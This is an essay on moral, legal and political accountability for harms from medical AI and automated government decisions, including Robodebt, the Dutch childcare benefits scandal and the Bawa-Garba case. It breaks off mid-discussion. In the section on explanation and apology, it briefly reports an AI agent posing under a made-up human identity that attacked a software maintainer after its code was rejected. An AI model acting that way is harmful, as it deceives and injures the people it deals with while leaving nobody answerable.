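One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a healthy person great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible for it, because the programmer did everything possible to prevent missed cancers, which are more dangerous. An expert couldn't check every result either, because the system is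 meant for places that don't have one.

The example also reveals a weakness in the argument. The programmer couldn't predict which patients would get a false alarm, but knew that some would and chose to accept that. Matthias says in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because it can't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But a surgeon who knows that 1 percent of patients suffer a complication must be able to justify operating, even without knowing which patients will suffer one. Similarly, the programmer can be asked to justify the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, even if nobody deserves blame for a particular false alarm.

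The second step is strongest for systems that keep learning during use. If the CT tool changes only when its developer updates it, the developer can test each version before release. Testing won't let the developer foresee every error, but it can show how often errors happen and in which kinds of patient.

### Is there really a gap?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts responses to the responsibility gap into three groups: those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem.

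Daniel Tigard is one of those who deny that there is a responsibility gap when no person is responsible. As Danaher (2022) summarises his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either we can trace responsibility to a person, and nothing is missing, or we can't, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. This works against people who want somebody punished whatever the facts are. It is less convincing as a response to the family in the CT case, who can reasonably want an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

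Königs challenges anyone who believes in responsibility gaps to say when they occur, though he doesn't deny that they could exist. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. It injures bystanders in a way she couldn't have predicted, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. The same goes for anyone who uses an autonomous system recklessly or maliciously. Königs therefore asks what conduct would be blameless when it leads an autonomous system to cause harm, but blameworthy when it leads an ordinary machine to do so.

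This is the best objection to the fourth step because it removes many supposed responsibility gaps at once. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly disclosing its dangers.

One possible answer to Königs is to compare the AI with the person it replaced. If a tired pathologist misreads a biopsy after only glancing at it, the pathologist is to blame. If people develop, test and use software carefully and it still makes the same mistake, perhaps nobody is to blame. Königs objects to a similar definition because whether the person would have been responsible depends on details that the definition leaves out. He is right that a careful pathologist can also make an innocent mistake. But the comparison does identify cases in which AI replaces a culpable error with a blameless one. If the software also makes fewer errors overall,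 many patients would happily accept the change.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there is a problem but think Matthias described only part of it. They divide it into four gaps:

- A culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap, where people can't explain their actions to each other, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
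- A public accountability gap, where citizens can't get an explanation from a public body.
- An active responsibility gap, where the people who design or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

They reject the idea behind the second step, that learning is the main cause. The problem of many hands is older than AI, and secretive companies can make even simple software impossible to scrutinise. They also reject the conclusion that the problem is intractable, and propose "meaningful human control" as a solution. This involves designing the technology and the organisation around it to respond to people's reasons and abilities.

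The division is useful because the gaps can occur separately. A doctor who can't explain a correct diagnosis has harmed nobody and so isn't to blame for anything, but the patient still lacks an explanation. The proposed solution is less developed. Better design can't guarantee that somebody will be at fault whenever a patient is injured, and it shouldn't. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept is defective and should be split into epistemic gaps and misalignments of control.

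### Are some gaps acceptable?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller think society can accept such failures from AI if it keeps them as rare as technology allows and limits the risk to each person. They reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is the point in dispute. That reply was strong when they made it, but it weakens as regulators and hospitals gain experience with particular tools.

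Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers tragic choices, in which a person can't meet one moral obligation without failing another. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or delegate it. If they delegate it to another person, that person takes on the guilt, whereas a machine feels none. Danaher concludes that delegating some tragic choices to machines can be worthwhile, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

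Danaher therefore accepts that gaps exist but rejects Matthias's assumption that they are always bad. He makes a reasonable case for sparing doctors some guilt, but doing so doesn't seem to require a gap in answerability. Someone has to decide that the machine will allocate ventilators and what rule it will follow, and a family whose relative was refused one can fairly ask that person to justify the decision. The argument also has little bearing on the CT case, because the radiologist did not have to sacrifice one patient's interests for another's to find out whether the scan showed a bleed.

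### Taking responsibility voluntarily

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener asks whether, when nobody is responsible for harm caused by AI, someone can take responsibility simply by saying so, much as a promise creates an obligation.

People can make themselves answerable for a fault by accepting responsibility for it, but they can't make themselves blameworthy this way. A manager who says "I will answer for this" takes on a duty to investigate, explain and try to put things right. If the manager instead says "blame me" for a fault that nobody could have detected, they don't become guilty, because the statement doesn't change what they did or knew.

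Goetze reaches a similar conclusion about software developers, but argues that they have a distinctive duty, and not merely the option, to take responsibility for harm an autonomous system causes. He accepts that there may be no human to blame, but says developers have this duty because their work closely connects them to the system's behaviour.

Kiener's and Goetze's approaches are compatible with the fifth step if "responsible" means "to blame", but not with the seventh, because taking responsibility is already a familiar moral practice. Taking responsibility is the most promising way to help the patient, who gets an explanation and some effort to make amends without anyone being blamed unfairly. One danger is that the wrong person volunteers or is pushed into it. A hospital could appoint a junior doctor as "AI lead" and expect them to answer for a tool they had no power to switch off.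 Whoever takes responsibility should have the relevant information and the authority to make changes.

Matthias's argument is therefore most convincing if it is only about blame. Nobody deserves blame for some of the harms AI causes, probably, but that does not mean nobody has to answer for them.

### What developers owe patients

Software companies often say that their tools only inform clinicians, who make the final decision. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM executive who said this about Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. On this view, a clinician who follows bad advice should have recognised it as bad.

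Smith and colleagues reply that clinicians can question a human colleague's reasoning, but often can't question software's. Clinicians would also struggle to spot errors in a system that the hospital uses because it can process information in ways they can't. Smith and colleagues argue that responsibility should be shared, because a company that intends its product to influence patients' care takes on a moral duty of care towards those patients, much as a clinician does. The company may have this duty whether or not a court would recognise one. On their account, a company that breaches the duty is responsible for the harm as long as it acted voluntarily and a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. Companies usually do act voluntarily, since nobody forces them to make medical AI.

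The foreseeability condition is harder to meet, but AI Clinician's developers might meet it. They can know that the electronic record omits some fluid losses and that this could mislead the system, even though they can't predict which patients it will recommend too much fluid for. If they know this and don't warn clinicians, they share the blame when a clinician gives too much fluid. A warning moves more of the responsibility to the clinician, who can see the patient.

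Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would be weaker if software provided adequate explanations, though they doubt it ever will. They may be conceding too much, because a company that sets out to influence treatment has a duty to the patient however clear its software is. Better explanations would give the clinician more responsibility but would not remove the company's.

Habli and colleagues also want to include the safety engineers who assess a system when deciding who is morally accountable. These engineers often write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They can't anticipate everything, especially when the AI changes how clinicians work, so Habli and colleagues want them to keep revising the safety case after the system is in use. The safety case also helps with moral accountability, because an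 engineer who has written down an assumption can later be asked why they made it and whether they checked that it was still true.

Some developers may not realise that they have such duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harmful effects isn't her job. She may be blameless on Zimmerman's account if she has never knowingly done wrong, whereas her sincerity doesn't necessarily excuse her on Sher's. Sher's account again seems better, because otherwise the surest way for a manager to avoid blame would be never to think about patients.

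### Can a hospital be to blame?

Porter and colleagues deny that AI can be morally responsible, partly because it lacks the relevant mental capacities. A hospital doesn't have a mind either, so to be consistent, they treat its moral responsibility as ultimately that of its members, who can choose and understand. It is still natural to say that the hospital should have had a procedure for disagreements between the tool and the radiologist, but on this view any moral responsibility for not having one ultimately belongs to its members.

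Danaher reports an argument by Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, that some AI systems may be similar enough to organisations to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility themselves. If a hospital can be responsible without having a single mind, perhaps software can be too.

A committee can make a decision that most of its members disagree with. Suppose three managers will buy the CT tool only if it is accurate and the staff are trained to use it. The first thinks both are true, the second thinks only that it is accurate, and the third thinks only that the staff are trained. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the committee buys the tool even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't.

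In such a case it would be misleading to say the managers simply wanted the tool. But they can still explain how they voted, notice that the procedure produced a strange result and change the procedure. Software can't do this on its own behalf, so List's comparison is a better argument for holding hospitals responsible than for holding AI responsible. Even after the managers leave, the hospital still has its records, its money and the power to change its procedures. It can owe the patient an explanation and some form of repair, although blame in the full sense belongs to people who could have acted differently.

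### Explanation, apology, trust and remorse

Moral accountability has no tribunal. It depends on how people treat each other.

Moral accountability usually begins when someone is asked to explain a decision. Habli and colleagues say that patients can reasonably ask why a clinician followed recommendations that the clinician did not fully control or understand. The clinician may be unable to explain how the software reached its result, but can say how well it performs, what they checked and why they trusted it. Saying only that the software recommended the decision is a poor answer because it leaves out the clinician's own reasons.

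Moral accountability also requires someone who can be asked to answer for what happened. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that attacked the maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system, under a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. That person may well have been to blame, but the maintainer had no way to confront them.

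An injured patient may want an apology. Porter and colleagues count demands for apology as a moral sanction, along with blame and indignation. Anyone can express sympathy by saying "I'm sorry this happened to you", but only the radiologist can honestly admit fault by saying "I'm sorry I didn't look again after the flag". A hospital can apologise for having no procedure, but if it apologises for the radiologist's carelessness while the radiologist stays silent, the family may reasonably feel that the apology is incomplete.

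People can also withdraw their trust. Goetze lists avoiding a wrongdoer among the ways we hold each other accountable, along with rebuke and shaming. Patients may ask for another doctor, and colleagues may stop seeking the radiologist's opinion. This can hurt a professional badly, but it is unreliable as a sanction because a rumour can damage trust in a careful radiologist as much as in a careless one.

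Blame ideally produces remorse. Goetze says that two important purposes of blame are to make wrongdoers acknowledge the moral reasons they ignored and to spur them to do better. Software can't feel remorse, so blaming it serves neither purpose. Nobody can force a person to feel remorse, though, and skillful pretense may be hard to detect.

Even people who did nothing wrong can feel something close to remorse. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret and gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The doctor who gave the t-PA in the CT case may feel the same way, even though it was reasonable to rely on the radiologist's report. The family can't reliably judge who was at fault by how distressed the doctor or a colleague seems, because conscientious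 people often feel worst about harm they could not have prevented.

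## How are governments held politically accountable for automated decisions?

Suppose the hospital in the CT case belongs to a public health service. The family could write to their member of parliament, who could ask the health minister why the hospital had no procedure for disagreements between the tool and a radiologist. The minister would have to answer, and could change the policy for every public hospital in the country.

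The best-documented cases of political accountability for automated decisions come from welfare. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people, and it took years to hold anyone accountable.

### From voters to officials and back

In political accountability, each group answers to the one that delegated power to it, so officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. In the British and Australian tradition, ministers answer for their departments' mistakes even if they knew nothing about them.

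Ministers depend on what officials tell them because they have little time to check it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the proposal for what became Australia's Robodebt scheme was one of 51 in a single budget submission in 2015. The Cabinet committee that approved it met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members worked mostly from summaries by the finance department.

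Automation makes this dependence riskier. An official who misunderstands a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but software applies the same mistake to everybody. Automation also leaves fewer officials who handle individual cases and might notice the error.

### Questions, committees, audits and inquiries

Parliamentary questions are the quickest way to get an answer on the record. But the member of parliament has to know what to ask, and the officials who draft the minister's reply may also run the automated system.

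Parliamentary committees can call witnesses, ask for documents and return to a subject over months, but their conclusions rarely bind anyone. An Australian Senate committee criticised the Robodebt scheme while it was still running, and ministers continued it anyway.

Auditors report to parliament but usually choose their own subjects, so they can test a system before anyone complains. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

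A public inquiry is the most thorough way to hold a government politically accountable. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt held 303 hours of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. However, the government in power usually decides whether to hold an inquiry and what it may examine.

The main sanctions are resignation and electoral defeat. Ministers may resign because parliament has lost confidence in them, or because their own party wants to end the bad publicity. Voters judge everything a government has done with a single vote, so it is hard to tell from an election result what they thought of any particular algorithm.

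### Systems bought from contractors

A contractor is outside the chain of delegation. It answers to the department, and only for what the contract requires. If a member of parliament asks why a purchased system refused someone a benefit, the minister may truthfully reply that the supplier treats its method as a trade secret. Officials may also not understand the system well enough to check the supplier's assurances.

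Parliament can still reasonably ask the minister why the department accepted such a contract, but the answer won't explain the refusal.

The British Post Office scandal shows how long a failure of accountability can last. Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches. Ministers accepted the Post Office's assurances that the software was reliable. In January 2024, more than two decades after the first prosecutions, a Fujitsu executive told a House of Commons committee that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation.

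### Robodebt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the annual totals employers had reported to the tax office, and told people to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the total, the software, which used no machine learning, divided the total evenly across the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn on full benefits.

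Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would spread their income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The system would then treat them as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and demand money back.

The department had compared these records for years, but compliance officers used to review about 20,000 cases a year and ask employers for details. By late 2016 the automated system was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the software would average most people's incomes. By 27 January 2017 it had averaged the incomes of 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online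 scheme.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, were the first to warn that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

The public complained once the letters went out. Wilkie (2023), an independent member of parliament, recalls alerting ministers and the Commonwealth Ombudsman as early as 2016, after hearing from distressed constituents. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. Newspapers reported on families who received demands at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

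The Ombudsman was the first outside body to investigate the scheme as a whole, but his investigation made the scheme harder to stop. Officials at the Department of Social Services gave him a false explanation of why their lawyers' 2014 warning no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

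Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which cancelled a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so few people outside government knew about them.

Court challenges ended the practice. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, both clients of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice, and in September the Solicitor-General concluded that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later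 it conceded Amato's case.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel a further A$1.751 billion in debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the government also settled a class action for A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs.

The governing coalition lost the election of May 2022. Nobody can say how many votes it lost because of Robodebt, but the result mattered because the new government set up the Royal Commission three months later. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Eight days after her report came out, Fadden held a by-election to replace Stuart Robert, one of the ministers who had been responsible for the scheme, and his party kept the seat.

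The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Future governments could publish a supplier's algorithm only if their contracts allowed it. In their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek count 56 recommendations and say the government accepted them all, at least in principle. Their count appears to leave out the last item on the Commission's list, which would end automatic confidentiality for Cabinet documents.

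### What individuals faced over Robodebt

A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times over the robodebt scheme (SBS News, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme.

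The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. They were Campbell, four other senior officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. In 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate, essentially because an investigation would add nothing of public value, according to *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025). After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and the commission had to reconsider.

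The new investigation, which ended in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

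Withnell and Wilson had already retired. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime, and a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to the commission's investigators.

Victims got more from a second settlement, which took account of evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. The government also plans a law to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the whole package of measures that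 included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score.

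Officials used the model to help choose whom to check, but the debts were so large because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, and refused payment plans to parents they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent.

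Removing the model would therefore not have been enough. Officials might have investigated different parents, but parents would still have faced ruinous debts.

In 2014 the tax authority stopped paying about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the decisions, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman became the first public body to take the families' side, recommending compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, had given her superiors similar advice that March, but they did not act on it. Her memo only became public in 2020.

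Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned the government, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept publishing what they found. Omtzigt did this even though his own party was in the governing coalition.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, abandoned it only in October 2019, and later apologised. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed data on nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

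Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, the day after Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as Labour leader.

Rutte's party still gained a seat at the election that March, going from 33 to 34, and he remained prime minister. Prosecutors had decided in January not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Palmen, whose warning had been ignored, joined the government in 2024 as the minister in charge of compensating the parents.

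The government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Early estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000. By 2025, roughly 69,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many of those recognised were still waiting for a decision on further losses.

### What politicians can do that courts and regulators can't

A court can decide whether a policy is lawful, but parliament and voters can also judge whether it is good. If the Australian parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow income averaging, Robodebt would have been just as unfair, but Amato would probably have lost in court. Ministers would still have had to defend the scheme to parliament and voters, and the Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition. Officials avoided that debate by telling Cabinet that no legislation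 was needed.

The Dutch case comes close to this example, because for years the country's highest benefits court treated the harsh rule as lawful. Parents needed politicians to admit that the rule was wrong and to change it.

Politicians can also pay people more than a court would order. The Dutch government chose a flat €30,000 so that parents would not have to prove each loss. Australians who wanted more than a refund had to rely on a class action.

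Political accountability is slow, however. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017, but income averaging continued for nearly three more years. In the Netherlands, more than three years passed between the Ombudsman's report and the government's resignation.

Political accountability is also partisan. Australia held its inquiry only after the governing party changed, and the new ministers had an obvious interest in exposing their opponents. The opposition leader accused them of timing the report to influence the Fadden by-election, but the reporting date was set a week before Robert's resignation triggered that by-election (The New Daily, 2023). The inquiry's political origins don't make its findings wrong, but they help explain why victims had to wait for it. Party loyalty doesn't always prevent scrutiny,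 as Omtzigt showed by persisting while his own party was in government.

Political consequences also depend only loosely on personal fault. Rutte resigned over the scandal and was back in charge of a new government within a year. Morrison's case is harder to judge. In February 2015 he signed a document warning that the scheme would need new legislation. The Cabinet submission in March said it wouldn't, and the Royal Commission criticised him for taking no step to make sure officials had dealt with the problem.

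The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he had seen no contradiction and had relied on his officials' assurance. It added that, if he had asked, they would probably have told him that the scheme complied with the law. It described ministers as ultimately responsible for such failures, though not necessarily because of any failing of their own.

That is a good defence against an accusation of dishonesty, which the anti-corruption commission had to consider, but a weaker defence of his work as a minister. He could have quickly asked what had happened to the legal problem, and officials would have had to commit themselves to an answer. Parliament and voters can reasonably expect a minister to ask, even if failing to do so is far from corruption.

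### The UK's Public Office (Accountability) Bill

Political forums can't hold governments accountable if officials mislead them, as the Ombudsman's first Robodebt report shows. The Royal Commission recommended that Australian officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The UK is close to adopting a broader duty in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. The name refers to the football stadium where a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters in 1989, and the police then covered up their own mistakes.

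The bill would create a "duty of candour and assistance" for public authorities and officials when they deal with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. It would also require public authorities to have codes of ethical conduct, and would make it a crime to breach the duty or to mislead the public (Liverpool FC, *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons*, 2026). Clinicians already have separate duties of candour towards patients.

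The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, according to *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026). A dispute over the intelligence services had delayed it. The government eventually agreed to include them, with a secure process for disclosing sensitive information. The bill then went to the House of Lords, and supporters expected it to become law within weeks. It was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) called for closer examination.

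If the duty of candour becomes law, an official who knew that an automated system was producing wrong debts would risk prosecution for hiding this from a public inquiry. But the duty would help only once an investigation had begun, and people who receive wrong debt notices need the truth long before then. Prosecutors would also have to prove any offence to the criminal standard, which the evidence against Withnell and Wilson could not meet.

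## How does a finding in one forum affect the others?

Nobody coordinates the forums that could examine the CT case, but each uses what the others produce. Judges consult professional guidance, disciplinary tribunals accept criminal convictions as proof, and a patient's lawyers may ask for a report that the hospital wrote for its own safety review. A decision in one forum could therefore settle part of the radiologist's case in another.

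### Borrowed standards

Berz explains that English judges in negligence cases increasingly rely on clinical guidelines, such as those from NICE, to find out what competent doctors do. Following a guideline is strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guideline itself was flawed. A doctor who departed from one needs to explain why, or the court may infer negligence.

Professional guidance can also shape the law. When the Supreme Court decided in *Montgomery* that doctors must tell patients about material risks, it drew on guidance from their regulator, the GMC, which already told doctors to do so. Doctors who had followed that guidance therefore had little to change.

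Regulators also rely on legal standards. The FSMB's guidance on AI, for example, refers to the standard of care. That standard depends largely on what competent doctors do, so relying on it becomes circular when doctors have no settled practice. Neither regulators nor courts have said exactly what a radiologist must do after disagreeing with a flag, and each could wait for the other. The radiologists' professional college could break the circle by recommending a second reading of every disputed stroke scan. The recommendation wouldn't be binding, but courts, the GMC and hospitals would probably all use it.

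Guidance meant to improve care can also become evidence against people who ignore it. If the GMC adopted New Zealand's rule on recording why a doctor rejected an AI recommendation, a patient's lawyer could use a missing note to suggest that the doctor had no good reason for rejecting it.

### Findings that travel

In the United States, a doctor's malpractice payments stay on record when the doctor changes jobs. An insurer or hospital that pays to settle a written claim against a doctor must report the payment, however small, to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in 1990. The state medical board also receives the report. Hospitals must check the database when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, but the public can't look doctors up. By law, a payment creates no presumption of malpractice, since insurers sometimes settle weak claims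 to save money, but a hospital will still see it when choosing between applicants.

The database covers individual practitioners, so it gives an incomplete picture of injuries involving AI. If the family in the CT case sued only the hospital and settled, the radiologist would normally not appear in the database. A payment by the developer wouldn't appear either. A hospital could therefore learn that a radiologist had once missed a bleed, but not that the AI tool involved had led to payments in five other states.

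A criminal conviction has the greatest effect in other forums. Under the GMC rules quoted in *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018), a certificate of conviction is conclusive evidence that the doctor committed the offence. The doctor can dispute it only by showing that the certificate refers to someone else. If the doctor received a prison sentence, even a suspended one, the GMC must send the case to a tribunal. An English civil court also presumes that a convicted person committed the offence, but lets them try to prove otherwise.

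GMC research on ten years of cases found that convictions were among the factors most closely associated with outcomes, according to Fitness to Practise News' *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics, most closely linked to...* (2026). The type and severity of the allegation and who had referred the doctor also mattered. Convictions usually concern serious conduct, so the association doesn't prove that tribunals are harsher because of the conviction itself.

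For some crimes, a conviction may soon also decide whether a doctor stays on the register. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* proposed removing doctors automatically, without a hearing, if they are convicted of certain offences, including many sexual offences.

A civil judgment has less force, and a tribunal would normally hear the evidence about the radiologist for itself, although the judgment might prompt the GMC to investigate. At present the GMC can't usually investigate allegations more than five years old unless the public interest requires it. The government's draft would abolish this limit, which could matter for brain injury claims because they can take many years to resolve.

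### From moral duty to legal duty

Most people would agree that a doctor who injures a patient by mistake should tell the patient, but the law of England and Wales was slow to require it. Robbie Powell died in 1990, aged ten, after doctors failed to diagnose a treatable disease. When his parents sued, the Court of Appeal held that the doctors had no free-standing legal duty to tell them the truth about his death.

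The GMC's code required doctors to explain mistakes and apologise for them well before any statute did. In 2013 a public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital recommended a legal duty of candour, and NHS trusts in England have had one since November 2014. The legal duty applies when something unintended or unexpected appears to have caused a patient significant harm. The trust must tell the patient or someone acting for them, give a true account of all the facts it knows, explain what it will investigate next and apologise. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, can prosecute trusts that fail to do so. The GMC still enforces the professional duty on individual doctors.

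The injury in the CT case is serious enough for the statutory duty to apply. If the trust knows about the AI tool's flag, it has to mention the flag, because an account of only a missed bleed would leave out an important fact. But a manager who read only the radiologist's report before the meeting might honestly not know about it. The duty is therefore much more useful if somebody checks the tool's records before speaking to the family.

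*Ethical Dilemmas and Legal Responsibilities in Patient Care* (Nacu, Constantin and Rogozea, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that hospitals often lack adequate procedures for disclosing errors. But only 17.5 percent of the studies were empirical, so the review is better evidence of scholars' concerns than of how many hospitals have the problem.

Doctors may also stay silent because they fear that an apology will lose them a court case. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of negligence. Most American states have apology laws too, but many protect only expressions of sympathy. In California, a patient's lawyer can't use "I'm sorry you were hurt" to prove liability but can use "I should have looked again after the flag". Colorado protects both statements when a health care provider makes them to a patient.

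Laws that protect only expressions of sympathy encourage doctors to give the least informative kind of apology, and may not reduce lawsuits. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that apology laws made claims more likely against American doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, and had no substantial effect on claims against surgeons. One possible reason for the increase is that an apology alerts the patient to a mistake, and a lawyer can then look for other evidence of it.

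### Evidence that one forum can use and another can't

People speak more freely about a mistake when nobody can use their answers against them, but the injured patient may need those answers. Many American states keep hospitals' internal peer reviews out of malpractice trials. In England, a court can usually order a hospital to disclose its safety report, unless the hospital wrote it mainly to prepare for litigation. But what witnesses tell England's national patient safety investigators normally stays confidential unless the High Court orders otherwise. A similar limit on the use of admissions helped two officials avoid prosecution over Robodebt.

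These protections make sense for opinions that people volunteer in order to learn from a mistake, but much less sense for a factual record, such as the time the AI flag appeared. The software records that time in the same way whether or not a court can read the log.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

The case of the paediatrician Hadiza Bawa-Garba, which did not involve AI, shows how criminal, professional and public judgements of one clinician can conflict when the hospital has also failed.

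On 18 February 2011 Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary limp and unresponsive. Bawa-Garba, a trainee recently back from 14 months of maternity leave, was the most senior junior doctor on duty in the children's assessment unit. She treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration, but he had pneumonia, which had led to septic shock. He died that evening.

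Bawa-Garba made serious mistakes. An X-ray taken just after noon would have revealed the pneumonia, but she didn't look at it until 3 pm. She spoke to a consultant twice without making clear how ill Jack was. The hospital also had problems. The unit was short of permanent nurses and had no consultant present all day. The computer system failed, so the results of blood tests Bawa-Garba had ordered in the morning didn't reach her until about 4.15 pm. She worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break.

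Prosecutors told her in 2012 that they would not charge her, but reviewed that decision after the inquest into Jack's death. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, which required it to find her conduct "truly exceptionally bad". The judge gave her a two-year suspended prison sentence. The jury also convicted a nurse, who later lost her registration, and acquitted the ward sister.

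The jurors never saw the hospital's own report on its failings, because the prosecution and defence had agreed to leave it out. The judge told them to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault and consider only whether the prosecution had proved its case against each defendant.

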